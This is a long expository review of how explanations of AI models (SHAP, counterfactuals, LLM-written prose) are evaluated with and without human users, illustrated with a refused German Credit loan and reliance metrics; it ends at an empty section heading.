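# Testing whether explanations of AI help the people who use them

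## What explanations of AI are and who uses them

Explainable AI, or XAI, is a research field that develops methods for showing people how an AI model works or why it produced a particular output. Expert systems in the 1970s could already list the hand-written rules behind a diagnosis. Machine learning brought strong new interest in explanations, because a neural network or a large collection of decision trees can predict well even though nobody, including its developers, can follow how it gets from the input to the answer. Banks, hospitals and courts use such models, and legislators have begun to require reasons for decisions. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) notes that a lender in the United States must state the "principal reasons" for turning down an applicant. The EU's AI Act gives people a right to a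 "clear and meaningful" explanation of decisions in high-risk areas such as credit and employment.

### One refused loan

German Credit is a public set of loan applications from 1970s Germany that researchers still use to test credit models. One applicant asked to borrow 5,096 Deutschmarks over 48 months and had between 0 and 200 marks in a checking account. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) trained a random forest (a model that pools the outputs of many decision trees) on these data. It estimated this applicant's credit risk at 70%, and a risk of 25% or more meant refusal.

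A feature attribution scores each part of the application by how much it contributed to that 70%. Van den Bulck and colleagues used SHAP, the most widely used method of this kind. SHAP averages what each feature adds over all the combinations in which it could join the others, a rule borrowed from game theory, where it is used to divide a payoff among players. In an invented example with two features, suppose the average risk is 20%, and that the loan length alone would move it to 50%, the balance alone to 30%, and both together to 70%. Loan length adds 30 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so it scores 35. The balance adds 10 or 20, so it scores 15. The scores add up to the 50-point difference between the average applicant and this one. In the real case, loan length scored highest, followed by the balance, and both pushed towards refusal, while the applicant's credit history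 pushed a little the other way. Another common method, LIME, makes small random changes to the application and fits a simple linear formula to how the output changes. When the input is an image, the scores belong to pixels, and software draws them as a coloured overlay called a saliency map.

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to differ for the output to change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) introduced the idea to this field with the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. The method searches, without looking inside the model, for a small change to the input that flips the result while everything else stays constant. For the German applicant, one candidate is "the same loan over 18 months". Only running the model on that altered application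 would show whether it is true. There are usually several true counterfactuals, and the smallest change may be useless to someone who cannot make it.

Example-based explanations show similar cases from the data. Here they could show a few earlier applicants with long loans and nearly empty accounts, along with the model's prediction for each.

The newest kind of explanation is a paragraph of prose. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) observes that neither loan officers nor applicants read a vector of scores. Developers have therefore started to give the scores to a language model and have it write the explanation. Van den Bulck and colleagues gave several models the three largest scores, the applicant's details and some averages for approved applicants, and asked for at most 250 words without the numerical scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced a paragraph that begins with the 70%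 and the 25% and calls the loan "dramatically longer than the average of around 18 months among approved applicants". It then covers the thin account and the helpful credit history, and ends by advising the applicant to ask for something closer to 18 months, perhaps borrow less, and build up the account first.

This is easily the most readable of the four. It also contains claims that are not in the scores. The language model supplied the reason that a low balance "signals limited financial cushion"; the random forest contains no such concept. The suggested 18 months is just the average among people who got their loans, and the procedure does not check whether the random forest would approve this applicant at 18 months. Van den Bulck and colleagues rate the paragraph as fully faithful, and it is faithful on what they measure (the order, direction and values of the features, and the stated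 risk), but their measures do not cover the advice.

When a language model makes the decision, its reasoning trace, the step-by-step text it produces before or with its answer, is another candidate explanation. According to *State over Tokens* (2025), this text often reads like a logical derivation but does not reliably reflect the process behind the answer.

### Opaque models and readable ones

All of these are post-hoc explanations, added after an opaque model has been trained. The alternative is a model simple enough to read. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of three if-then rules that predict re-arrest from a person's age and number of past crimes, and compares them with COMPAS, a proprietary tool for US courts that needs more than 130 inputs. With three such rules for credit, the loan officer could look up which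 one applied to the applicant.

Rudin's argument against post-hoc explanation is nearly a proof. An explanation that agreed with the model everywhere could replace it, so a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. Even if it is right nine times in ten, the reader can't tell which cases it gets wrong. An explanation can also match a model's predictions but misstate how the model made them. Age and criminal record correlate with race in the US data, so a simple explanatory model could use race alone to reproduce the predictions of a court tool that never used race. A judge would then read that the defendant is high-risk because of being black. Rudin also denies that readable models are generally less accurate, at least for structured records like loan files.

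How exact an explanation needs to be depends on its purpose. In *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, Liao and Varshney (2021) point out that approximate rules can be enough for someone who only wants to anticipate what a model will do, but that diagnosing a problem precisely may require the causal chain. For many current systems, a readable model is not an option. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), including Rudin, prefer readable models where feasible but concede that large language models have no known readable form.

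It is also easy to overstate how readable a model is. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) says that a model should not be called "inherently interpretable" until someone has verified it. Researchers had treated attention weights, the numbers that set how much a language model draws on each word of its input, as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on them. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model an engineer can read may still be too complex for a bank customer.

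### Four groups of users

The loan officer decides with AI advice. The officer sees the 70% and has to accept the refusal or overrule it, sometimes knowing things about the applicant that aren't in any database. A doctor with a diagnostic system and a judge with a risk score are in the same position. All three need explanations that help them tell good advice from bad.

The decision is about the applicant, who has no decision to make about the model. Wachter and colleagues list three things an applicant may want: to understand the refusal, to contest it, or to learn what to change for next time. Contestation means getting the past decision overturned, while recourse means changing one's situation to get a better decision later.

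Developers want to repair the model. Reading the paragraph about the German applicant, they might find it odd that many approved applicants had no checking account on record. That could be a real pattern in lending or an accident of how the bank collected its data. If it is an accident, the model has learned something that will fail elsewhere.

Auditors examine a model that other people built, for a regulator, for a court or as independent researchers. They can learn little from one refused application. Van den Bulck and colleagues kept sex, age and foreign-worker status out of the random forest's inputs, but an auditor would still want to know whether, across all the applications, other fields stand in for them. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that the formality and documentation auditors require can conflict with the simplicity that end-users look for.

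Other lists of users include the one in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), which has a bank executive who wants assurance that the model is reasonable overall. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) sorts people by technical expertise instead of by task. Sorting by task is more useful for testing because each task has a result to record, such as a correct decision, a successful appeal or a fault found. It is still coarse, because the same person can need different explanations at different times. Liao and Varshney give the example of a doctor who wants an overview of a system when starting to use it and later wants the reasoning about one patient.

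The kinds of explanation do not match these needs one to one. Liao and colleagues interviewed 20 designers and sorted users' questions into nine categories. State and colleagues used those categories to choose methods for a loan scenario. They matched a feature attribution for one decision to "Why?" and a counterfactual to "Why not?" and "How to be that?". An applicant who asks what to change but is given an attribution gets a correct answer to a different question. Some categories, such as how well the model performs and what data went into it, need information that none of the four explanations of the German loan was designed to give.

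### Trust, reliance and human factors

Trust is a person's belief that the system will perform well, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is the act of following the system's advice. A person can easily have one without the other. For example, an officer with forty files to clear before lunch may distrust the system but still accept every recommendation.

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. Formulas for reliance start from counts of these cases. More trust is not a benefit in itself, because an explanation that makes the officer readier to accept every recommendation leads them to accept more bad ones as well as more good ones.

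The forty files are an example of a human factor, which is any feature of people or their situation, such as expertise, motivation, workload or culture, that changes how they use a system. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, had already suggested that explanation needs vary with expertise and with the time available, since someone at a hospital bedside has only moments to understand an explanation that a scientist could study for hours.

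### Faithful and convincing are different things

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model actually did. Jacovi and Goldberg set it against plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so researchers test faithfulness by proxy, most often by removing inputs. Write *s* for the model's score and suppose an explanation cites only the loan length. Two standard tests are then:

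- comprehensiveness = *s*(full application) − *s*(application without the loan length), which should be large;
- sufficiency = *s*(full application) − *s*(loan length alone), which should be small.

Now suppose the size of the loan carries nearly the same information as its length. Removing the length hardly changes the risk, so the explanation does badly on comprehensiveness. The length alone keeps the risk high, so the explanation does well on sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and conclude that choosing between them requires an argument about what the explanation is for.

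Even an explanation that passes every such test can fail to help its reader. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family that applies for US public housing. The family has assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a home that is fit to live in, and either fact alone bars admission. A language model is given the rules and generates an explanation that attributes the refusal to the family's assets and cites the correct regulation. The explanation is true, but when the family brings its assets under the limit and applies again, it is refused because of the home.

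Explanations also fail in more ordinary ways. Loan applicants cannot be expected to know what a SHAP value of +0.135 means. Paterakis and colleagues describe engineers who give decision-makers a ranked list of influential variables when the decision-makers wanted to know what would happen if they intervened. Saliency maps show which parts of an image a network uses, but not how it uses them. Rudin shows two maps for the same photograph of a dog, one giving the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same.

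Conversely, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), an explanation can be fluent, coherent and persuasive and still miss the computation that produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who mistakes it for the model's real reasoning about a defendant. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue, because one use of explanations is to persuade people.

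An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for its output. It highlights random meaningful words when the output is correct and random punctuation when the output is wrong. Users soon find the meaningful words more convincing, accept those outputs, and do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. This might be a good tool for a loan officer for as long as the pattern held, but a developer who searched the highlighted words for a fault in the model would be wasting their time. Better decisions are therefore not evidence that an explanation is faithful, and a faithfulness score cannot replace observing people as they use the explanation.

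### Three levels of evaluation

Much of the vocabulary for testing explanations comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim. In 2017 they complained that the field largely judged interpretability by "you'll know it when you see it", and they proposed three levels of evaluation.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing real tasks, such as loan officers deciding loan applications or doctors making diagnoses. Researchers can shorten the task if experts are hard to get. Doshi-Velez and Kim want explanations written by humans as a baseline. This type of evaluation gives the most direct evidence and is the most expensive.

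Human-grounded evaluation uses people, often lay people, on simplified tasks. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, or say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. In another task, called forward simulation, they see a loan application with its explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Such tests are cheaper and easier to control, but predicting that the model will refuse a loan doesn't show that a participant can tell when the refusal is wrong.

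Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. A computer scores the explanation on a formal property, such as how few features it includes or how it performs in a removal test. Later writers often call this functional evaluation, and call a test in which people use the explanations a user study.

Doshi-Velez and Kim thought computed scores were most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of model or property being scored. They also accepted these scores for immature methods and for cases where experiments with people would be unethical. Their two examples of sound evaluation with computed scores were improving the accuracy of a model already known to be interpretable and producing sparser explanations than a rival method. They noted that both examples assume someone has already run the experiments with people.

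## Why few explanation methods have been tested on people

Despite Doshi-Velez and Kim's advice, most papers that introduce an explanation method at an AI conference contain no experiment with people at all.

### From expert systems to user studies

Designers of AI explanations were neglecting users before the recent boom in machine learning. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review for the US defence research agency DARPA, describes three generations of systems that explain themselves, starting with expert systems. Those systems listed rules that could be unfamiliar to users, and their designers generally ignored what users already knew and what they were trying to do. Designers were also vague about what explanations were for, such as helping a user predict what the system would do next or justifying what it had just done. The review predicted that designers of the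 third generation, which is built on machine learning, would have to relearn many of these lessons.

DARPA planned its XAI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021 to help end users understand, trust and manage AI systems (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program*). The programme included tests with people from the start. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*, describe evaluations of whether explanations improved users' understanding, trust and performance at a task. One team, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), reports in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* that participants formed "fantastically wrong mental models" of the AI and often held on to them, which no computed score could have shown.

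The best-known criticism of the field dates from the programme's first year. In *Explainable AI*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) argued that AI researchers were building explanations "for ourselves, rather than for the intended users". They adapted this complaint from the software designer Alan Cooper, who had written that programmers left in charge of design make software for people like themselves. As a quick check, they scored the reading list of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. Of its 17 papers on the topic, three were reviews or position papers with nothing to test, and four of the other 14 had evaluated their explanations with data from human behaviour. The developers of LIME had run a series of experiments with people, but had not drawn on existing research about how people explain things.

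Miller and colleagues thought that research on how people explain things had a lot to offer. One of its main findings is that a why-question usually contains an unstated comparison. Someone who asks why Mr Jones opened the window may be wondering why he didn't turn on the air conditioning, and "because he was hot" is then a poor answer. An applicant who asks why the bank refused the loan may mean "instead of offering me a smaller one", and a developer who has never talked to an applicant could easily miss that.

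Human-centred work grew afterwards. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found 97 papers with user studies at nine conferences over five years. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) covers 121 studies with people.

### How many papers include a test with people

Those counts don't show what share of the field the studies make up. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, searched the titles of papers from twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020, and read the main text of those that qualified. Of the 312 that introduced an explanation method, 22% had a user study. A third offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that look reasonable and may have been picked for that reason. Domain experts took part in 23% of the user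 studies, or about 5% of all the papers. Over the period, computed evaluation became slightly more common and purely anecdotal evidence slightly less common, but the share of papers with user studies stayed at around 20%.

A more recent figure is lower. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from recent meetings of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine-learning conferences. In the model's answers, 11% of the papers claimed to include a user study, with little variation between meetings. The researchers checked 25 randomly chosen answers by hand and agreed with 22. But they sampled from the answers to all 20 questions, so on average only about one of the 25 would have concerned user studies, and the 11% could be off by several points.

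The two figures come from different samples, so they don't show that testing halved after 2020. Nauta and colleagues included conferences on computer vision, language and web search. When Moshkovitz and colleagues ran their procedure on smaller samples from the vision conference CVPR and the language conference ACL, they got 19% and 20%, close to the older figure. Their main sample also has many papers on mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside a network and often isn't meant for end users.

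In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found some kind of human study in 0.7% of papers on explainable AI. They worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a database of research papers, and found 18,254 with a phrase such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning" in the title or abstract. A second search narrowed these to 253 that also had a phrase suggesting a test with people. Three people scored each of the 253. They set aside 16 as off topic, found some kind of human study in 128 and found none in 109. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, that they had expected 30% or 40%.

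The 0.7% is much too low, because nobody read the other 18,001 papers. To pass the second search, a title or abstract needed a word like "human" or "user" just before a word like "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview". "User study" and "we recruited 60 radiologists" do not match. The share that Nauta and colleagues report works out to about 69 papers with user studies, from twelve conferences in a period that ended in 2020. That is more than half of Suh's 128. For *Position*, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) collected 607 XAI papers with user studies.

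Suh and colleagues expected this objection and reply that even a tenfold error would only raise the figure to 7%. That is true, but their search can't show that the error is at most tenfold. The total of 18,254 is also flawed, because it includes papers that use explanations to make scientific discoveries, which Suh and colleagues agree probably don't need a user study, and misses papers whose only term for the subject is "interpretable neural networks".

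The result from the smaller set is more solid. Of the 237 on-topic papers that used the vocabulary of human testing in their titles or abstracts, 46% contained no human test of the explanations. That is a high proportion, even though some of these papers had used human data only to train the model, so not all of them had claimed to run such a test. Some of the 128 papers that did test their explanations on people had weak tests. Suh and colleagues found evaluations that asked participants little more than whether they thought the output was explainable, yes or no.

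Roughly 10% to 20% of explanation papers at the major AI conferences include any test with people. The one survey that checked for tests with domain experts found them in about 5% of papers. In computer security, *SoK* (2022) found user studies in 14% of the papers it reviewed, with a median of eight participants. No reliable figure exists for the literature as a whole.

LIME's developers tested its explanations on people in 2016, DARPA funded such tests from 2017, and hundreds of studies have now been published. But this testing never became routine among the people who invent explanation methods, and tests with the intended users doing their own work are still rare.

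### Why researchers skip the test

The obvious explanation is that user studies take time and money. *SoK* points out that security analysts' time is expensive, and that researchers often do a qualitative analysis themselves instead. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023), written by researchers who had run such studies on real uses, calls them time-consuming. This is believable, but nobody seems to have measured how much it matters, and Moshkovitz and colleagues offer the explanation only "anecdotally". It explains why few studies use experts better than why there are few user studies overall. Testing lay people on a crowdsourcing site is fairly cheap, yet about four in five of the papers in Nauta's sample had no user study. Suh and colleagues add that machine-learning benchmarks also took a long time to collect and contain human biases, and the field uses them anyway.

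What conferences reward probably matters as well. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 77% of the papers proposed a new method. They want reviewers to treat the design of an evaluation as a contribution in its own right, and Pičulin and colleagues ask for the same appreciation of good user studies. The trouble with this evidence is that it covers only accepted papers. It can't distinguish reviewers who turn user studies down from researchers who never submit any. There is a hint of the second in Srinivas (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*. Srinivas helped to organise a 2023 workshop specifically for applications of XAI, and few papers about applications arrived. (A workshop paper doesn't do much for a career, so perhaps the incentive was just too weak.)

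There is better evidence of a split between machine learning and human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers. The people who invent explanation methods and the people trained to test them largely publish in different places. Moshkovitz and colleagues left human-computer interaction conferences out of their survey, and they acknowledge that user studies are more common there. Even among papers that do include user studies, Rong and colleagues found few references to research on cognition or psychology.

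A tiny sample suggests that knowing about the criticism is not enough to get machine-learning researchers to test their explanations on people. Only 11 of the 253 papers in Suh's smaller set cited Miller and colleagues, and six of those 11 had tested their explanations on people, about the same rate as the rest.

Unclear aims may be part of the reason. A test needs a task, and researchers can't choose one until they decide what the explanation is for. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* criticizes how evaluation has turned into checking explanations against every criterion that doesn't depend on a task. Moshkovitz and colleagues found a formal definition of explainability in only 11% of papers, but this is weak evidence of unclear aims, since a paper can state a clear purpose without mathematics. No one has checked whether papers with a clear purpose are more likely to include a user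 study.

In their papers, some researchers say that their model is explainable by design and so needs no experiment. Others treat an explanation as obviously clear because it is short or in plain English. Suh and colleagues came across the first argument, as did Nauta and colleagues. It fails because, as Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out, somebody still has to verify that the model is readable. Suh and colleagues also cite a study in which domain experts were badly overconfident about how well they understood methods they had helped create.

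When Suh's team presented their results on explainable AI, researchers in medicine and in privacy and security said their fields had the same gap. One person who worked on disability described developers who tested tools for blind people on sighted people wearing blindfolds.

### The case for evaluating without people

Some researchers leave people out of their tests on principle, and they have good arguments. Functional evaluation is cheap and repeatable, and a small change of settings can produce thousands of different explanations, far more than any group of participants could look at. Nauta and colleagues collect further arguments from the literature. Results from user studies are hard to replicate or compare. Critics say crowdsourcing sites pay workers poorly. A user study done too early can lead researchers to abandon a promising idea.

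The most serious argument against testing explanations on people is that a method can score badly for accurately reporting that a model does something strange, because people tend to prefer explanations that are simple and match what they expected. Suppose a credit model has picked up a meaningless pattern in the loan purpose field. A faithful explanation would cite the loan purpose, and a loan officer might well mark it down as nonsense, even though the fault is in the model.

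A saliency map can also convince people without explaining the model. Some maps look very much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in any picture and uses no information about the model. On a photograph of a bird, such a map outlines the bird, and a viewer will probably find that convincing. People can't tell from the map alone whether it depends on what the network learned, but a computed test can show when it doesn't. The researcher replaces the network's learned parameters with random ones and draws the map again. If the map stays the same, it wasn't explaining what the network learned. If it changes, it may still be wrong in other ways.

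Critics reply that functional evaluation has often not been used this way. Among the papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed, those that computed any score most often covered only one property, and that property was often coherence, or agreement with what people already believe. One such score checks whether a heatmap covers the object that a person would point to. Coherence scores favour the explanations people expect, which is the same bias that defenders of functional evaluation object to in user studies, and they don't measure whether the explanation helped anyone. Practice may have improved since, as 56% of the papers in the later survey claimed to test faithfulness.

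A faithful explanation can also fail to help its reader, as the refused housing application showed. *SoK* adds that people are unlikely to use an explanation they can't understand, however correct it is. Suh and colleagues compare untested explanations to a drug that a company sells based on simulations and trials in mice.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Miller and colleagues never asked for an experiment in every paper, and they accepted computed measures in place of experiments on people for methods in early development. Moshkovitz and colleagues criticize methods that are presented as helping somebody, and exempt research on model internals that aims at scientific understanding. That exemption seems right. If a researcher claims that a certain group of neurons detects negation, the way to check is to interfere with the neurons and see what the network does. Testing the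 claim on users would add nothing. The exemption no longer applies once someone offers the same finding to auditors as a tool, because they are then making a claim about what auditors can do with it.

For methods meant to help people, Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest treating each computed score as a hypothesis. For example, shorter explanations might help loan officers notice wrong refusals. Researchers would first test this with loan officers, and if it held, they could use length as a stand-in for helpfulness while they refined the method for that task. The result would not carry over to applicants preparing an appeal, who might need the details that the shorter explanations left out.

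## Stating what the explanation should achieve and measuring it

A study of whether shorter explanations help loan officers notice wrongly refused applications has a user, a decision and a result to record. Most evaluations are vaguer. *An Overview of the Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (XAI)* (2024) sorted a sample of studies by purpose. The purpose of 69% was to try out a type of explanation or interface, usually in an invented scenario, while the purpose of only 7% was to make explanations work in a particular application.

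### Explanations as a means to an end

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) argue in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an explanation is valuable only to the extent that it improves somebody's decisions, so researchers should write down the decision first. This means listing the choices, the unknown fact that makes one choice better than another, the payoff from each choice, and the information the person has.

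For the German loan, the choices are to approve or refuse, and the unknown fact is whether the applicant would repay. The information is the application, the AI's 70% figure and the explanation. The payoff is harder to specify, but the 25% threshold implies one. A lender who refuses a loan when the risk of default reaches 25% is acting as if a default costs three times what a repaid loan earns, because one default in four loans would then wipe out the profit on the other three.

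Next comes a calculation that involves no explanations. It needs past cases with known outcomes, and it compares two averages:

- baseline = the average payoff from making the same choice in every case, whichever choice is best;
- benchmark = the average payoff of an ideal decision-maker who knows how all the information relates to the outcome and uses it perfectly.

The difference is the most that anyone could gain by looking at individual cases. Guo and colleagues work it out for a doctor who decides whether to order an invasive biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease has a payoff of 1 and a needless one has a payoff of 0. Doing no biopsy always has a payoff of 0.5, since nobody then learns whether the patient was ill. On a set of hospital records and chest X-rays, the benchmark was about 0.12 above the baseline, or roughly a quarter of the baseline. If the difference had been close to zero,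 there would have been no point in testing any explanation on this decision. (The estimate takes some care. Every X-ray is different, so a program that memorised which picture went with which outcome would look like an ideal decision-maker. The researchers group similar cases together and check the result on cases they held back.)

Explanations can help because people are not perfect reasoners. Software computes a feature attribution or a counterfactual from the application and the model's output, so a perfect reasoner who had both would gain nothing from the explanation. But an officer with forty files may overlook a nearly empty checking account until a list of scores puts it near the top. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman calls this "unlocking" information that was already in the case.

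An explanation can't help people by telling them what they have already noticed. Guo and colleagues therefore collect decisions from people who work without explanations, calculate the best payoff anyone could get from those decisions alone, and subtract it from the benchmark. If a worthwhile gap remains, they run an experiment that gives explanations to a randomly chosen subset of people, then measure how much of the gap the explanations closed.

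They applied this to two earlier experiments. In the first, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, and without explanations their judgements achieved only about a fifth of the possible gain. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, showing similar reviews raised it by 8, and highlighting random words raised it by 7. In the second, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. According to the calculation, those explanations contained almost nothing that people's own judgements lacked.

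Guo and colleagues write that their method would have predicted the second result. That is probably true, but they already knew the result when they applied the method. The first experiment is a bigger problem for the method, because random highlighting gave most of the benefit of real highlighting. A large gap shows room for improvement, but an explanation can close part of it for reasons unrelated to its content.

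The scheme also fits an applicant choosing what to change before applying again, and a developer whose payoff depends on correctly naming a fault. It works less well when the payoff leaves out something that matters to the decision. One reader of Hullman's article imagined a loan officer who learns that the AI rejected an applicant for low job security, and that the job is insecure because the applicant is trans. The officer might reasonably approve the loan even if that lowers the bank's expected profit. Hullman agreed that a fuller theory should cover explanations that reveal a badly specified goal. Until such a theory exists, researchers who use this method should say whose payoff they are measuring.

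### Ratings of trust and satisfaction

Questionnaires are the cheapest way to involve people. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023, *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*) used a typical one after an experiment in which 199 people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's advice. Participants rated statements such as "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy" from 1 to 7. Average trust was 4.45 among those who got only advice and 4.40 among those who also got explanations, which highlighted the words that influenced the AI. A researcher who had only the questionnaire would have concluded that the explanations had no effect, but they changed how often people took good advice.

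In this experiment, people who trusted the AI more were more likely to switch to its advice when it was right, but also more likely to give up a correct answer when it was wrong.

A person's stated trust in a system is still a weak predictor of how often they will follow its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants' ratings of their trust in a system and their intention to rely on it had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, accounting for about 18% of the variation. Participants who used the underlying evidence more gave lower ratings, perhaps because distrustful people check more.

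Ratings of satisfaction and helpfulness are useful for finding out whether people understand the interface and would be willing to use the system, but they can't show whether people make good decisions when they use it.

### Predicting the model's output

In forward simulation, participants predict what the model will do. Their predictions are either right or wrong, so the method looks more rigorous than a questionnaire. But participants have to study the explanation to make them, whereas someone making a real decision can skip the explanation and accept the model's advice.

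*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) put the same explanations through both kinds of test. Participants looked at 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI, right about 75% of the time, judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients. One type of explanation showed four photographs of similar meals, and the other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. Each participant who got explanations saw one type in the first half of the session and the other in the second.

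In the first experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. They were right 64% of the time with either explanation. They trusted the AI slightly more when the explanation showed similar meals (3.55 versus 3.40 on a five-point scale), and 62% said they would rather use that version to judge food.

In the second experiment, 102 people judged the meals themselves. Of these, 65 got AI advice with explanations, 19 got the advice alone and 18 had no AI. This time trust was higher with the ingredient lists (3.68 against 3.44), and 63% preferred them. But when the AI was wrong, people gave the right answer 63% of the time with the similar meals and only 48% of the time with the ingredient lists. When the AI was right, there was little difference (78% and 81%).

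Based on the prediction scores, a researcher would have judged the two explanations equal. Based on the ratings from the first experiment, they would have chosen the safer explanation, apparently by luck, but based on those from the second, they would have chosen the one that left people more exposed to the AI's mistakes.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that ingredient lists take more effort to check, so people who only wanted to get through the meals accepted the advice without checking. Participants in the prediction task had rated the lists as more demanding. The team asked another 11 people to do the decision task while thinking aloud. Eight of them preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction task. The researchers think having to talk made participants pay more attention. If so, thinking aloud, a standard method for observing how people use explanations, also changes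 how they use them, though 11 people is a small sample.

The researchers repeated both experiments with nearly the same set-up and got the same main results. The study shows that prediction tasks and ratings can mislead, but it used only two explanations and one everyday topic, so it can't show how often they do. A researcher who relies on these measures needs some evidence that they work for the decision in question.

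The same study found that people who saw explanations were right more often than those who saw advice alone (74% against 68%). This finding is less reliable because the advice-only group had only 19 people, and the statistical test appears to treat about 2,000 answers as independent even though each person gave 24 of them. Someone who accepted every piece of advice would have been right 75% of the time.

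### Counting changes of mind

Reliance is behaviour, so researchers can measure it by counting. The usual procedure has two steps: the person answers, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. Two simple measures are:

- agreement = final answers that match the advice ÷ all answers;
- switching = first answers changed to match the advice ÷ first answers that differed from it.

When the answer is a number, such as an estimated risk, researchers can use the weight of advice, which is (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate). If an officer moves from 40% to 55% after the AI estimates 70%, the weight of advice is 0.5. All three measures show how much the AI influenced the officer, but an officer could score highly on any of them by following bad advice.

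Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that take account of who was right:

- relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to follow right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that got right advice;
- relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that got wrong advice.

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a person who always recognised good advice would score 1 on both. The measures exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because those cases don't show whether the person relied on the AI.

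Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 applications, each of which should be either approved or refused. The AI is right on 80. The officer's first answer is wrong on 30 of those 80 and right on 10 of the other 20. The table shows how many final answers are right, assuming the officer never changes an answer the AI agrees with.

| Who is right at first | Cases | Right at the end, advice alone | Right at the end, with explanations |
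|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Only the AI | 30 | 15 | 24 |
| Only the officer | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 72 | 77 |

Relative AI reliance rises from 15/30 = 0.5 to 24/30 = 0.8, while relative self-reliance falls from 7/10 = 0.7 to 3/10 = 0.3. Accuracy rises by five points, so the explanations would look like a success if accuracy were the only measure reported. But the officer has become much worse at resisting bad advice, and the gain depends on the AI giving so little of it. The officer would do better still by accepting all of this AI's advice, which would score 80. Ideal reliance, which means switching in all 30 cases in the second group and none in the third, would score 90.

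In an experiment reported in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people switched to correct advice more often when explanations included examples than when they only showed features. But people shown examples also kept their own correct answers less often than people given no explanation. Both effects were statistically significant, but their sizes are very uncertain. The estimate for the second ranges from 1 to 25 percentage points.

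*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that plain-language explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. People corrected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations had about the same effect on following right advice as on following wrong advice, so there was no evidence that they helped people tell the two apart. If most advice is right, an overall score can rise just because people follow more of it, whether right or wrong.

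Schemmer and colleagues got a more hopeful result with the fake reviews. Highlighting raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, a borderline significant increase. Relative self-reliance fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, which was not significant. Their conclusion that people were not simply following more advice is too strong, because each figure has a standard error of about 3 points. The data are therefore compatible with a ten-point fall in self-reliance, about as large as the rise in AI reliance.

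### Accuracy and time

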